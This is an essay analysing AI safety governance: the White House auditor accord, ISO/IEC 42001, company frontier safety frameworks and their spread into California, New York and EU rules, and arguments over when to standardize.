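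The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The problem is real, but the schedule is odd because each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to check. Stan adds that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

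Companies have only a month between the roadmap and the standards to try anything new, so most will probably write down what they already do. The standards are also internal, and nothing in the published commitments requires the six to match. If they don't, customers and regulators won't be able to compare the companies, and a careless company could make its existing poor practices its standard. Even so, a written standard gives a board something to hold managers to, which an unwritten habit doesn't.

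The task force that agreed on the dates may not want to go much further. *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. Much as ISO 9001 does for quality, it sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and review its own work. It applies to a bank that uses AI as well as to a company that develops it, and an outside body can certify that an organisation follows it.

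Like an ISO 9001 certificate, an ISO 42001 certificate is no evidence that a company's products, in this case its models, are any better. It also doesn't give the company a presumption of compliance under European law, which only standards cited in the Official Journal can do. Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch* therefore discusses ISO 42001 together with EN 18286 when explaining what evidence companies need under the AI Act. A company selling in Europe may end up following both standards.

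### How company frameworks became the model

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023, after working on it with METR. METR proposed a general version later that month. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, described the common structure as an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y. He argued that companies could build a prototype for regulation by adopting such commitments voluntarily.

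In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. Only twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, but they included the leading American developers.

Karnofsky's prediction about regulation held up well. According to Zhang and colleagues, the frameworks informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if a model has them. New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, has nearly the same text but higher maximum penalties, with $3 million for repeat violations compared with $1 million in California. In China, the Shanghai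 AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

A format for safety policies that one company devised with a small non-profit reached European and American rulebooks in about two years, without approval from a formal standards body. It is now a de facto standard for such policies.

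### What the three questions show

The earlier three-question test also works for these efforts if "technology" means a way of managing or checking AI.

| Effort | In use when written? | Rival versions? | Users committed? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU standards for high-risk AI, requested 2023 | The AI was, but agreed ways to meet the Act weren't | Many | Hardly any | Anticipatory |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Management systems were, but rarely for AI | A few | Hardly any | Anticipatory, on an old template |
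| Company frameworks, from 2023 | No | One at first, twelve by the end of 2025 | More each year | Anticipatory at first, now de facto |
| Code of Practice, 2025 | Yes, at leading developers | One framework per company | Some | Participatory |
| NIST zero drafts, from 2025 | Documentation yes, testing partly | Many | Some | Participatory |
| White House accord's internal standards, due 2027 | Partly, inside the companies | Probably one per company | Some | Participatory |

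None of them is fully responsive, because most developers have not settled on a practice. The accord could come close if the six companies just write down their existing controls, but each would be recording its own practice, and the industry would still lack a common one.

### Is anything locked in?

The content of the frameworks is still easy to change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. California's law, already in force by then, requires developers to follow their published frameworks but doesn't stop them from rewriting those frameworks. METR's policy director was worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without crossing any clear line.

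The format would be harder to replace. If researchers concluded that some other approach worked better than thresholds, companies would have to rewrite their policies, two states would have to amend their laws, and the EU would have to revise its Code. Faveri and colleagues argue more generally that rule-makers who copy existing rules make things simpler for companies but further entrench those rules. The format also has gaps. A document organised around what one model can do has no obvious place for risks that arise when many models work together.

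This lock-in is mild so far. About a dozen developers have frameworks, few enough that they could agree on a change, as the American railways did with their gauges. The laws are also general enough to allow different thresholds. The narrow window David describes is closing for the frameworks' format but is still open for their content.

Incompatible practices may become entrenched first in incident reporting. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents, and the Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Different deadlines are only an inconvenience, but if each authority also collects different facts in different categories, researchers will struggle to combine the records, and a common form will become harder to introduce with each year of reports.

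### The case for standardizing now

Trout and colleagues want private bodies to write prescriptive standards for AI agents without waiting for a long record of losses. They take as their example Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity. Auditors would check companies against the standards, and insurers would use the results to decide whom to cover. A private body can revise a standard faster than a legislature can revise a law, and the price of insurance gives companies a reason to comply before any law requires it.

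Zhang and colleagues also recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks. They call for standardized tests of dangerous abilities, which would give everyone involved a common measure. They treat Anthropic's change of policy as evidence that voluntary commitments may not last.

The best argument for this position is that the subject gets settled even when standards committees delay. While they deliberated, the companies' own format spread into law, and anyone who would have preferred a different format has already lost most of the chance to argue for it.

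The comparison with electricity is weaker for catastrophic AI risk. When an approved wire caused a fire, insurers paid for the damage and had a reason to ask why the test had missed the fault. Nobody has comparable evidence for tests of catastrophic risk, so a prescriptive standard could require a test that doesn't work. Insurers could learn from ordinary losses, such as those caused by a chatbot that invents a refund policy, and standards for those may be worth writing now. Trout and colleagues accept that catastrophes would need separate arrangements, including government backstops. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would gain from such standards, so the argument deserves scrutiny but shouldn't be dismissed for that reason.

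### The case for waiting

Anthropic argued for waiting in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. The bill would have let the state sue developers over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred, and would have set up a state office to oversee them. Anthropic said safety practice for frontier models was too new for this, because a state agency might well be wrong about which measures prevent catastrophes, and developers would then spend their effort complying with the wrong ones. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to face liability if a catastrophe happened, with the quality of the plan counting for or against them.

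This is close to Choi's argument for experimenting. If nobody knows which of several methods is best, a rule that imposes one of them stops people from finding out. Under the proposal, developers would still have had to publish plans and answer for the results. After the bill's author amended it, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it that September.

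One objection to waiting is that it helps only if people learn from it. In Choi's model, users see how both technologies performed, whereas AI developers publish their results unevenly. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Liability also works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets and would pay only after the catastrophe.

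Anthropic's later experience weakens the case further. In 2026 it gave up its promise to pause, saying that a single company can't easily do so while its competitors carry on. If that's right, leaving developers to experiment won't produce expensive safeguards, however well they work, because no company will want to be the only one using them. This is an argument for a common rule on expensive safeguards, even if the details of testing stay open.

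### Principles first, then rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a middle course. A principle might say that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for a particular ability with a particular protocol. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they cost regulators more to enforce and leave companies unsure what counts as compliance.

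"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, closely supervise how they do so, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time, and some can do so sooner than others. This recommendation is based on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

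Two cases suggest that setting general rules first and detailed criteria later can work. The EU's Code set out general responsibilities for risk in July 2025, and the Commission's checklist followed 15 months later. In China, rules of August 2023 required security assessments before a generative AI service opened to the public, and in April 2025 a national standard, GB/T 45654, set concrete criteria for 31 categories of risk. The Chinese case is weaker evidence for frontier safety because the standard mostly covers issues such as content, discrimination and individual rights. An assessor can judge from a chatbot's answers whether they are discriminatory, but has no similarly direct way to check whether a model would help someone develop a weapon.

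The main difficulty is that a principle restrains a company only if someone competent can tell the company that its interpretation is too weak. The Commission has an AI Office with technical staff, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026. The White House accord adopts only the first of the recommendation's three parts. It has general commitments and a schedule, but no regulator to judge whether a company's minimum standard is good enough.

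The middle course also leaves open when to replace a principle with a rule. Companies fill in the details in the meantime, and if a regulator waits too long, theirs may be the only practice available to copy. Close supervision from the start reduces this danger, because the regulator can compare how several developers interpret the same principle before any one interpretation takes over. Setting a review date for each principle when adopting it would also help, though Europe's experience with its own deadlines suggests that governments will sometimes miss those dates too.
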